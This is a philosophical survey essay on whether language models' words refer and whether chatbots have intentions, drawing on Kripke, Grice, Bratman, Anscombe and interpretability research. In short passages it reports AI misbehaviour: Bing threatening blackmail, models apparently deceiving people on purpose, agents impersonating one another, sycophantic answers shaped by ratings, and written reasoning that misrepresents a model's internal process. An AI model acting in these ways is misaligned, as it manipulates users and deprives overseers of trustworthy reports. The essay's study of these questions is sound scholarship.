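Some philosophers give the history of words an even larger role, at least for names. They start from *Naming and Necessity* (1980), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, which describes how names come to refer to things. Someone gives a person or thing a name, others pick the name up, and each new speaker refers to the same thing through the chain of earlier uses. Speakers need to know very little about it. If someone's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb, they still refer to Einstein when they say so, and what they say about him is false.

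Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only source on the mathematician Peano is a false sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, although his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. They also borrow a case from Hilary Putnam. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because she relies on others in her community who know the difference.

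For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is whether a model belongs to a community whose use of the name "Peano" goes back to Peano. So it is no objection that the model has never had contact with him, or that text alone cannot show what its words stand for, since Luke has the same limitations. They think the model's fluent conversation counts in favour of its belonging to such a community, though they don't claim to have proved it.

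Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this leaves out Kripke's own requirement that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Otherwise, someone who heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to her pet aardvark would refer to the emperor whenever she called the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, which many speakers could not put into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention would not settle which sense of "bat" a speaker is using, and that language models lack even intentions this slight.

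In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that Kripke's account requires only something that keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, which need not be an intention. In people it usually is an intention, but in a language model it is the design, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts use them. The owner who names his aardvark "Napoleon" breaks the continuity on purpose, and nothing comparable happens when a model outputs "Napoleon was born in Corsica."

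Green doubts that models use words in exactly the same way people do. In some training texts, people describe what is in front of them, such as a red beach ball, which a model without perception cannot do. Koch's account doesn't need so close a match, since a blind speaker and a sighted one can refer to the same beach ball. Green also objects that the account covers names and words for kinds of things, but not words like "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming anything. Green's own test, sensitivity to grammar, applies to every kind of word. In Green's view, a speaker who passes it utters words with their ordinary meaning, and so can utter a truth in Swahili without understanding it. Koch has since defended the Kripkean account in a reply.

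In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) argues that training cannot continue a chain of communication, because it uses texts only as data about which words follow which. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in Kant and A. J. Ayer, with no interest in what either of them was saying. This comparison understates the connection to the texts, because training, unlike counting, produces a system that goes on using the names in new sentences shaped by what people wrote with them. Wheeler himself says that such a system has implicitly taken in a semantics and a conception of the world.

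Wheeler also thinks the output has meaning, which he traces to the designers' intention that the system give true and relevant answers. For example, he and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and a message from their bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them even though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. But the bank has a customer record for each Samuel, just as the station sign has a timetable. A chatbot's designers have only a general aim that its answers be true, and to have that aim they must already take the answers to be in English, so the aim seems to rely on the meanings of English words rather than supply them.

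Names that many people share are a problem for any account based on history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what "Muhammad" would refer to in a model's output. If a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training data, the model might refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. Attention again solves much of the problem, since the model's representation of a name varies with the text around it. For the cases that remain, Green accepts that "Aristotle" is ambiguous between the philosopher and the shipping magnate, as it sometimes is when people use it.

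### Consumers of names

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, thought that the intention Kripke described was not enough even for people. His best-known example is "Madagascar", once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, even though he intended to use it as others did. In later work Evans described a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it, as everyone alive today does with the name "Aristotle".

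Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of names. They have stored the relevant information, since they can answer questions about the bearer of a name and rephrase or expand their answers. Consumers use names in the full sense, though the practice of using a name can't exist without producers. This explains how a model could use words meaningfully and still depend on people. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so Grindrod must drop that requirement. His description of models as mere consumers also fits a text-only chatbot better than an agent. An agent that opens an online store, names a product and then changes its price has dealings with the thing it named, as producers do.

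Grindrod reaches a similar result using the work of Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by why people keep reproducing it. A word survives because it has a function that serves both speakers and hearers. A particular instance of the word has meaning if this function helps explain why it was produced. An ant's trail that happens to look like a word has no meaning, because the word's function doesn't help explain the trail. Grindrod thinks the function also explains too little about the output of a *bigram model*, a program that chooses each word based only on the word before it. It explains more about the output of a large language model, because training has made the model sensitive to the reasons people had for using a word where they did.

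### Libraries and photocopiers

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what other people have written, rather than librarians, who can tell a visitor something new. On this view, a model's output has only derived meaning, as a photocopied book does. The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences that appear in none of their training texts.

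Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can also derive its meaning from old texts if the model is sensitive to *intelligibility*. An expression is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it according to that language's conventions. A monkey at a typewriter may type an intelligible sentence, but it would have been just as likely to press those keys if the result had been gibberish. They think a language model produces a sentence partly because the sentence is intelligible.

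Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, but say this is only because the copier preserves Carson's text. To show that language models respond to something other than intelligibility, they imagine a community that writes English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal numbers as a model trained on ours and produce the same strings.

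But a photocopier would fail this test too. If Carson had written the same letters in English*, the copier would have produced the same page, and the page would have had its English* meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so a machine's output can't be meaningless just because the machine would have produced the same marks in either language. The real difference between a model and a copier is that the model makes new sentences. Readers can check whether those sentences follow the conventions of English, and the sentences nearly always do.

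### Meaning from relations among concepts

The accounts based on history all try to connect words with things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning depends on such a connection. They ask the reader to imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps larger than a house. Nobody who knows the word "stamp" has considered everything it could apply to, but people do know how stamps are related to payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, students learn something about force, mass and acceleration from the way the equation f = ma relates them, even if they cannot say what any of them ultimately is. Philosophers call a concept's relations to other concepts its *conceptual role*.

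Piantadosi and Hill think that a model trained on enough text can recover many of the relations between people's concepts, because those concepts shape what people write. They treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role. Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut, but it would still know a good deal about coconuts. Before people discovered that water is H₂O, they also lacked part of the concept of water, but the word still meant something to them.

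The view that a concept's relations to other concepts determine its meaning is plausible for "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", but less so for "Madrid". In Putnam's best-known thought experiment, the liquid in the rivers of a planet called Twin Earth looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have related "water" to rain, thirst and rivers in the same ways, yet they would have been talking about different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen take this to show that history can determine reference where the relations among concepts do not. Baggio and Murphy reply from an internalist position, which holds that meaning depends on what is in the speaker's mind.

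Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that relations cannot give even "and" its meaning. The rule that "A and B" is true only if both parts are true has the same pattern as an electronic gate that gives a high voltage only if both inputs are high. So the pattern alone cannot make a symbol mean "and" unless what it joins can already be true. This is a fair objection to relations on their own, but a model trained on English also has the history, and both seem necessary. The history can connect "Madrid" with a city, while the relations let the model use the name sensibly in sentences nobody has written before.

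### Order with and without a history

On all these accounts, apart from Wheeler's appeal to the designers, the output needs no intention behind it, and defenders of the arrangement view can agree. The dispute is over whether intelligible order is enough or the words also need a history.

Random text does not distinguish Griffiths's view from Stone and Stojnić's. Koch imagines a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher". Nothing in the generator responded to how these words fit together, so on the most promising reading of Griffiths's definition it has composed nothing. Its letters also did not come from anyone's use of Kripke's name. A generator that picks whole words at random from an English dictionary is a harder case, because its words have a history. If it produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the words may well have their ordinary meanings, but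 their order is an accident. Griffiths can deny that the generator has composed a sentence, and Stone and Stojnić can add that nothing connects it with a conversation.

A language model that came into existence by accident better distinguishes Griffiths's definition from the accounts based on history. Wheeler adapts the idea from Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of Davidson that lightning creates in a swamp. The accidental model is identical to a trained one, but no human text has influenced it. It chooses each token based on how that token fits with the earlier ones, and English speakers can read the result, so by Griffiths's definition it writes. On the accounts based on history, its "Madrid" does not name anything.

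The case is far-fetched, and people may not trust their judgements about it. Grindrod describes one that engineers could build, a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions nobody has connected with anything. The model would continue the texts skilfully and follow the grammar, but its sentences would not be about anything. Griffiths can say that nobody could understand them, so they are not in intelligible order. That is the right result, but it shows that "intelligible" in his definition depends on people using the words for something. Green's test has the same limitation, since this model is also sensitive to grammar.

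New names are harder for the accounts based on history to explain, because they have no earlier uses from which to inherit a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe them. It produced "Marion Starlight", whom it described as involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Since GPT-4 could not have borrowed the name from anyone, they conclude that GPT-4 must have intended to refer to him, which would make it more like a librarian than a library.

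Stone and Stojnić reply that the intention is unnecessary here too. Suppose a friend playing the same game gives a similar description but has misremembered the facts and is thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary. Stone and Stojnić hold that the description is still about Robespierre. In a second case, the friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant the names the other way round. They hold that Ted is still the rooster.

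The drawing example is convincing because the sentence specifies which animal is which. The Barras case is less convincing, since many people would say that the friend was talking about Barras and got the facts wrong. Luke's "Peano" did not come to refer to Gödel just because Gödel fitted the description. Stone and Stojnić can answer that a name's first use is special, because the circumstances in which someone introduces it help determine what it stands for. In GPT-4's case, those circumstances included a request to rename a real person, and there is no sign that the new name was for anyone other than Robespierre. The arrangement view has no comparable explanation, because the same sentences in the same order could open a novel in which "Marion Starlight" referred to no real person.

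## Whether chatbots have intentions

Lederman and Mahowald think GPT-4 must have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models intend nothing. But philosophers have several accounts of what an intention is, and a chatbot could have intentions according to one account but not the others.

Grice's standard requires the speaker to intend an effect on a hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. The speaker therefore needs some understanding of the hearer's mind.

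The American philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment to a plan, which does not require a hearer. As Stone and Stojnić summarise this approach, people who form an intention commit themselves to certain actions and outcomes, and then mostly consider only options that fit. A woman who intends to take the morning train to Toledo looks up the platform and turns down an invitation to breakfast. If she merely wanted to get to Toledo, she would still be comparing ways to travel, and might find a cheaper seat on the bus.

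For Anscombe and Wittgenstein, an intention shows in the circumstances of an act and in how the agent responds to the question "Why?". The shop assistant who wishes her two-hundredth customer a nice day has an intention in this sense, even though she plans nothing. Grice's analysis of speaker meaning requires an intention aimed at a hearer, but Michaels's version of the intention view requires only something like an intention in Anscombe's sense.

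### The argument from ratings

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions because of how developers train them. Developers use people's ratings to build a *reward model*, a program that scores texts, and then adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score highly. Nothing guarantees that the reward model will favour texts that convey a particular proposition. Suppose a user asks whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and adds that he thinks it is Sydney. A chatbot trained for high scores might output "Yes, it's Canberra", because "Yes" tends to score well whatever comes after it.

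Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots meet Bratman's standard. Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards whichever choice scores best, and it is unclear why this should commit the system to any outcome. Grice's standard is even harder to meet. The scores combine the preferences of many paid raters and do not reflect what the current user believes. Stone and Stojnić wonder what it would mean for a reward model to require that an output work through the user's recognition of an intention.

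Like Franke's argument from training goals, this one is about what shaped the chatbot, which may differ from what the chatbot does when it answers. Models are also scored on their success at tasks, and raters' tastes don't affect those scores. The argument does show that nobody can assume training on ratings produces intentions about hearers, but it doesn't rule out that such training could produce them.

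### Causes and other minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models cannot have intentions about mental states, the kind Grice's standard requires. He takes no position on whether they have intentions at all.

His argument begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. In Murcia, Spain, church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on days within a month of the church's prayers for it than on other days. So P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain). The economists who studied these records do not think prayer brings rain. In that region, long droughts tend to end in rain, and they also lead people to pray. Pearl writes P(rain | do(prayer)) for the probability of rain if someone makes the prayer happen,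 whatever the weather has been. If the economists are right, this is no higher than P(rain). The correlation fits both the explanation that prayer brings rain and the explanation that drought precedes both, so a learner who has only correlations cannot tell which is true. Pearl concludes that any learner must start with some causal assumptions, and that standard language models have none.

Tiehen then adds a common view in psychology, that people understand one another by means of a *theory of mind*, a largely unspoken theory of how beliefs, desires and other mental states cause behaviour. A system that does not understand causes cannot have such a theory, so it has no concept of belief and cannot intend anyone to believe anything. Tiehen imagines that a church in Murcia uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. The chatbot may output "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a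 drought, but it isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might hear the words and respond. Tiehen grants that the words keep their ordinary meaning, but denies that the chatbot means anything by them.

The weakest step is applying Pearl's point to language models. Pearl's point concerns learners who have only correlations, but a model's training text also contains the economists' explanation and many reports of experiments. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only how the word "cause" goes with other words. That may be right, but it depends on whether a model can get concepts from text, which Pearl's point doesn't settle. In reinforcement learning, a model also acts and receives a score, and an agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program is intervening in Pearl's sense.

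Language models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and children have to say where Sally will look for it. GPT-4 passed a version in which someone moves a file between shared folders. Street and colleagues, whose results Tiehen reports, tested understanding of thoughts about thoughts, such as "I know that you believe that I want...". When these were six levels deep, GPT-4 answered 93% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for people.

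Tiehen replies that a model could pass theory-of-mind tests by learning how mental *words* go together. People can see Joanna crying but have to infer that she is in pain, whereas in a text the word "pain" is as visible as "crying". If he is right, high scores are poor evidence that a model understands minds, so he looks at what models do outside the tests. He expects a system with that understanding to use it constantly to get what it wanted, by lying, pleading, threatening or trading information. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but never acted as if it meant to. Tiehen says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of goals would be far more convincing than any test score. He grants that work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), which appears to show models deliberately deceiving people, is relevant to his argument.

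During OpenAI's evaluations, some agents that shared a message board impersonated others. Impersonation usually works by giving readers a false belief about who wrote a message, so this looks like the kind of evidence Tiehen asks for. The evidence would be stronger if the impersonators had chosen whom to imitate based on what their readers were likely to believe.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether a model would use what it knew about a character's beliefs to choose an action. They ran 200 simulations, each with two characters. In one simulation, the speaker asks the listener, "Can you open the window?", but the window's handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is more likely to be asking whether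 the window opens despite the broken handle. The model chose the listener's next action from four options, and often chose one that did not fit the characters' beliefs.

This test is closer to conversation than the story about Sally, because what the listener should do depends on what the speaker meant. But Lombardi and Lenci tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in November 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. Failing such a test also doesn't show that a system has no theory of mind, since people often misread what a speaker wants and still have intentions about what others will think.

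### From answers to intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the debate should start from what chatbots can be seen to do. They treat it as an observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and tells the user that it is Paris. They then add a series of links between mental features. In their view, anything that answers questions performs speech acts, speech acts are actions, and anything that acts has intentions, which set the goals of its actions and shape their form. Similar links lead from reliable answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and plans.

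Cappelen and Dever treat intelligent behaviour as evidence of a mind, and do not claim that it is all there is to having one. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife has good reason to think that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. In the same way, Cappelen and Dever think that imaginary systems which behave intelligently without having minds, such as Bender and Koller's octopus, show only that the evidence *could* mislead.

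One way to resist is to accept that chatbots answer questions but deny that anything further follows. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They reply that people constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, as teachers do with tests, and that Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently. Without one, Claude's run of correct answers looks like a fluke.

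Adam has a possible reason to doubt that giving reliable answers implies having intentions. A railway station machine that displays the platform for any train a passenger types in also gives reliable answers, and nobody thinks it has intentions. Its answers are not flukes, because people know how it gets them. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the station machine does only one thing, whereas ChatGPT also edits drafts, tells jokes and accepts corrections. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the range of a chatbot's behaviour rather than on a general link between answering and intending.

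Other critics accept the links but argue in the opposite direction. If whatever answers a question has intentions, and chatbots are too unlike people to have any, then chatbots do not really answer questions. The links are consistent with both arguments, so the choice between them depends on whether one is more confident that chatbots answer questions or that they have no intentions.

Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, objects that chatbots invent evidence for false claims as readily as they state true ones. She concludes that their outputs aim at plausibility rather than truth, so they have meaning but are not assertions. Cappelen and Dever answer that humans are also biased and often talk nonsense, yet most theorists still think humans aim at truth. Even if Borg is right about assertion, her objection does little to show that chatbots have no intentions, since a salesman who cares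 only about sounding plausible still has a fairly clear intention.

Even if the argument works, it has little bearing on Grice's standard, because an intention can set the goal of an action and shape its form without being meant for a hearer to recognise. Cappelen and Dever also think people can learn about a chatbot's mind without looking inside it, just as they learn about one another's minds without looking inside their heads. Still, some researchers have looked inside language models for signs of planning.

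### Planning a rhyme

A model that produces one token at a time could write a rhyming couplet by starting the second line before choosing a rhyme and looking for one at the end, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated which method Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was using. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line about hunger "like a starving rabbit".

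The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green", the final word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote different words leading up to "habit". In 70% of cases in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with a word the researchers had planted. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have been planning in the others, or their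 method may have failed to detect the planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of models that anyone can download. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a model represents a later word and this causes it to produce that word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit the later one. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces "accountant". Of the five models whose insides they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), did this reliably. Removing its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an".

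These models did less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the models had also written towards that rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written after this change and from the original lines. They then had each model complete both sets while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words in the altered lines had not made it any more likely. The larger models did show signs of planning short phrases, such as "in the night".

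Other attempts suggest that planning depends on model size. *Where's the Plan? (2026)* reports that information about the rhyme becomes readable at the line break as models get larger. Hanna and Ameisen point out that readable information may not affect the output, but *What's the plan? (2026)* reports that changing the internal state at the line break redirects the rhyme in some models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no such effect in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Planting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the whole internal state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He treats this as a limit on where the original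 finding holds, not a refutation, since his models were between a hundred and a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These experiments bear on Bratman's standard. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a representation of the goal formed before the intermediate words and influenced some of them, which is part of what a plan does. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which looks more like having two options open than having settled on one. Someone committed to a plan would also tend to keep to it when a tempting alternative came up, and the researchers did not test for that. The results do not bear on Grice's standard, because a poet can plan a rhyme without thinking of a reader.

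### Disowning a word

Anscombe's standard suggests another kind of experiment. People who have done something by accident reject the question "Why did you do that?", and they usually know it was an accident without having to observe themselves. Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could tell in a similar way which of their outputs they had intended, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

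Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as the model's own reply. In the next turn, the model said that the word had been an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but inserted a pattern of activity that represents bread into the model's internal states from before the reply. This time the model accepted the word as its own and said that it had meant it. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the text alone cannot explain the different answers. Lindsey concludes that the model consulted its earlier internal states to decide whether it was responsible for the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, showed this most strongly.

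In a related experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might insert a concept into their internal states and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported nothing in 100 trials without an insertion. He stresses that the models still usually fail. *Can LLMs Introspect? (2026)* mentions a successful replication with a Qwen model, but also an objection by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably tell what, and often guess a common word. The paper grants that models can detect an inserted concept, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it.

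This doubt applies to the "bread" experiment too. Inserting the concept may only have made the word seem less out of place. But people may also notice slips of the tongue because a word does not match what they were about to say, so this explanation would not make the model's behaviour very different from theirs.

The experiment may not test Anscombe's account at all. In the second conversation, the model claimed an intention it had never had, because Lindsey had planted a state that made the claim seem right. This is interesting evidence for philosophers who think an intention is an inner state that comes before an action and causes it. Anscombe rejected that view. For her, the model's answer would have to make sense in light of what it was doing, and a single planted word gives little to judge the answer against.

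Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used longer passages. They found simple preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as preferring indie games to blockbusters, then inserted text in which the model seemed to argue for the opposite. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified such text as not its own in 9–35% of cases, and it never disowned text it had produced. It often returned to its usual preference without noticing, or at least without mentioning, the interference. This experiment bears on the third standard more directly than the "bread" experiment does, because the model's behaviour shows a stable preference that a reason could appeal to. However, detection depended partly on differences of style, so the model wasn't always relying on knowledge of what it had meant.

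Models are less reliable at describing how they reach their answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it gave the correct sum, 95, and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the model, one set of features had computed that the sum was near 92, while another had computed that it ended in 5. Anscombe's "Why?" is a request for a reason, not a mechanism, and people are also poor at describing how they do mental arithmetic. A more worrying problem, which Lindsey and colleagues note, is that the reasoning models write out often misrepresents what happens inside them. If the reason a model gives for recommending a medicine had no influence on the recommendation, its answer to "Why?" is only a plausible story.

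### Plans that last

The agents of 2026 carry out tasks much longer than writing a couplet. They divide the work into steps, write plans into files and return to them hours or days later. A person could not open an online store without planning, which suggests, but does not prove, that agents that do so have intentions in Bratman's sense.

But completing a long task doesn't require commitment. A navigation app that recalculates the route at every junction will get the driver to Toledo, although it would drop any route as soon as a faster one appeared. An agent could similarly finish a project by repeatedly working out the best next step. To tell whether it was committed, one would need to know what it does when its plans conflict, or when a slightly better option turns up halfway through. A committed agent that had decided to open its store on Friday, for example, would turn down other work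 that would take up Friday, without reconsidering the opening date.

Stone and Stojnić think that agentic systems make it harder, if anything, to attribute communicative intentions. Instructions from developers, search results and written reasoning may constrain the model's choices, but they don't make it better at recognising what the user needs to know. The same preferences, learned from ratings, still select the output. This point is reasonable on Grice's standard but less convincing on Bratman's, because constraining later choices is much of a plan's purpose. When an agent writes that it will launch on Friday and reads this again on Wednesday, its earlier decision can rule out options, as a diary note does for a person. It doesn't seem to matter that the plan is in a file, since people also forget what they have decided and look it up.

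Whether the agent treats the decision as its own matters more. Wang and colleagues showed models records of software tasks and asked whether they had produced the earlier steps. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim the steps if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. An agent might still carry on with a plan it would disown if asked, just as someone can keep to a routine without remembering how it began. But these answers cast doubt on whether agents recognise their past decisions as their own commitments. The agents of 2026 probably meet part of Bratman's standard, since they choose means to an end and their earlier choices limit their later ones. It is less clear whether they also resist reconsidering those choices.

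### The hearer's recognition

None of these experiments shows that a model meets Grice's standard. The work on rhymes involves no hearer, and the work on disowned words concerns what a model can detect about itself. Theory-of-mind tests come closer, but a system could predict what Sally believes without intending anyone to believe anything.

A better test could build on Grice's contrast between the photograph, which convinces Mr X whatever anyone intends, and the drawing, which does not. Researchers could give an agent something to report and vary whether its reader takes its messages for deliberate reports or for automatic test output. If the agent has the intention Grice describes, it should rely on its own statement when the reader can recognise that it is deliberately reporting something. When the reader can't, it should look for evidence that would convince the reader anyway, such as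 a log file.

The agents that began signing their messages after others had impersonated them did something similar outside an experiment. A signature adds nothing to what a message states. It helps only if readers are more or less willing to act on the message depending on who they think sent it, and the agents started signing when readers could no longer be sure who the sender was. The agents may have just copied what human engineers do in such cases, but this explanation would be less likely if they stopped signing for readers who could recognise them another way.

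## Whether ordinary usage settles the question

Someone who tells a friend that ChatGPT said the museum was closed has not checked whether ChatGPT plans ahead or thinks about its readers, and the friend doesn't ask. If competent English speakers use "said" this easily, perhaps they already know that chatbots say things, and the experiments on planning test something else.

The philosophers who took this kind of evidence most seriously worked mainly in Oxford in the 1940s and 1950s, and Austin was among the most influential. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)*, he thought that studying everyday expressions could expose philosophers' misuse of ordinary words and reveal features of the things those words describe. His essay "A Plea for Excuses" argues that ordinary words deserve this attention because they contain the distinctions people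 have found worth drawing over many generations. In one example, a man aims at his own donkey but shoots his neighbour's. He shot it by mistake if he confused the two animals, but by accident if they moved as he fired. Most English speakers can tell which phrase fits which case, though few could define either. The evidence is this ability to tell when a word applies, not how often people use it. Austin did not think this evidence decided everything. In a remark quoted on the page for InteLex's *The Works of J. L. Austin*, he says that ordinary language is "not the last word" but "the first word".

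### Mates, Cavell and the need for surveys

Hansen's *Must We Measure What We Mean?* reconstructs a 1957 debate between two Berkeley philosophers, Benson Mates and Stanley Cavell, about whether claims about "what we say" need surveys to support them. Mates's main example was Gilbert Ryle's claim that people ordinarily discuss whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been someone's fault. But Austin, who was also at Oxford, had written that people can make a gift voluntarily. Mates asked what hope there was of wider agreement if two Oxford professors could not agree. He added that even if people did mostly use "voluntary" about misdeeds, this might only be because they talk more about what they disapprove of. He thought researchers should find out what a word means by observing many uses of it, and also by asking speakers to define it and pressing them with counterexamples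 until they settled on a definition.

In *Must We Mean What We Say?*, Cavell replied that native speakers do not generally need evidence about what people say in their language, because they are the source of that evidence. If they could not tell what is English, a survey would have nothing to count. Checking with another speaker when unsure is sensible but not necessary. Cavell also thought that Mates had misjudged the disagreement between Ryle and Austin. Austin's example of a gift was a counterexample to Ryle's generalisation, and Ryle would probably have accepted it, so nobody needed a poll to correct him. The generalisation needed only a small repair. People ask whether a gift was voluntary when something about it is odd, for instance if someone who usually gives the neighbourhood policeman a bottle at Christmas gives him a cheque for $1,000.

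The philosophers Fodor and Katz objected that speaking a language is different from making claims about how its speakers talk, and that such claims are empirical. People do make mistakes about their own speech. Hansen mentions Philadelphians who told the linguist William Labov that they never used "anymore" to mean "nowadays", and then used it that way. In the experiments Hansen reviews, people's judgements about whether a sentence is acceptable mostly agree, but their judgements about what a name refers to vary much more.

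Hansen defends Cavell in a different way. If someone is tempted to break a promise, a friend may say "We keep our promises." The friend is invoking a rule, not making a prediction, and can do so as one of the people it binds. Claims about what "we" say can work similarly. Hamawaki (2021), in *Stanley Cavell on What We Say*, also reads them as marking the limits of coherent speech, not as generalisations about a group. Sandis, in *No Picnic*, argues that Cavell's defence works equally well against today's experimental philosophers, who test such claims with questionnaires.

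This defence is strongest where speakers share a settled practice, as they do with "voluntary". Chatbots are too new for many generations to have drawn distinctions about them. In "Other Minds" (1946), Austin imagines a goldfinch that suddenly quotes Virginia Woolf, and says that in such a case "words literally fail us". A philosopher who claims "we do not say that machines promise" may be proposing a rule rather than reporting one, and other competent speakers can reject it. Surveys are therefore more useful here than in Ryle's case, because they can show whether speakers share a practice that a philosopher could report.

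### Clocks, metaphors and false beliefs

"The clock says ten past four" and "the sign says the train is late" are also ordinary English. If "ChatGPT says" is like them, it shows very little. One reply is that people also report that a chatbot answered, explained itself and then took it back, which nobody says of a clock. But this richer vocabulary doesn't prove that "say" has a different sense in the two cases. When a word has two senses, using it once for both usually sounds like a joke, as in "The landlord and the lease both expired in May." "Ana and the station clock both say it's ten past four" doesn't sound like a joke, which suggests that "say" has one broad sense that covers people, chatbots and clocks. If so, a chatbot literally says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but critics can accept this with little change to their view. The broad sense also doesn't support the arrangement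 view's account of what saying is, since a clock with hands says the time without arranging any words.

The American philosopher John Searle would have objected even to the word "literally". In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he notes that people say an automatic door knows when to open, but argues that this is a metaphor and proves nothing about the door. Stone and Stojnić apply his point to the columnist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days and wrote that GPT-5 "found" him almost a dozen. They accept that "found" may be a metaphor, as it is in "the test found". But Klein also wrote that the camps were real, and he enrolled his children in one. He was treating the names in the output as names of actual camps, whether or not "found" is a metaphor.

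Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers another non-literal reading. On this account, as on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and users make believe that they have meaning. The pretence can still teach people about the real world, as when someone explains that an Italian town is on the heel of the boot. Mallory's account is compatible with the fact that people settle arguments about what a chatbot said by opening the transcript, since they also settle arguments about what Hamlet said by opening the play.

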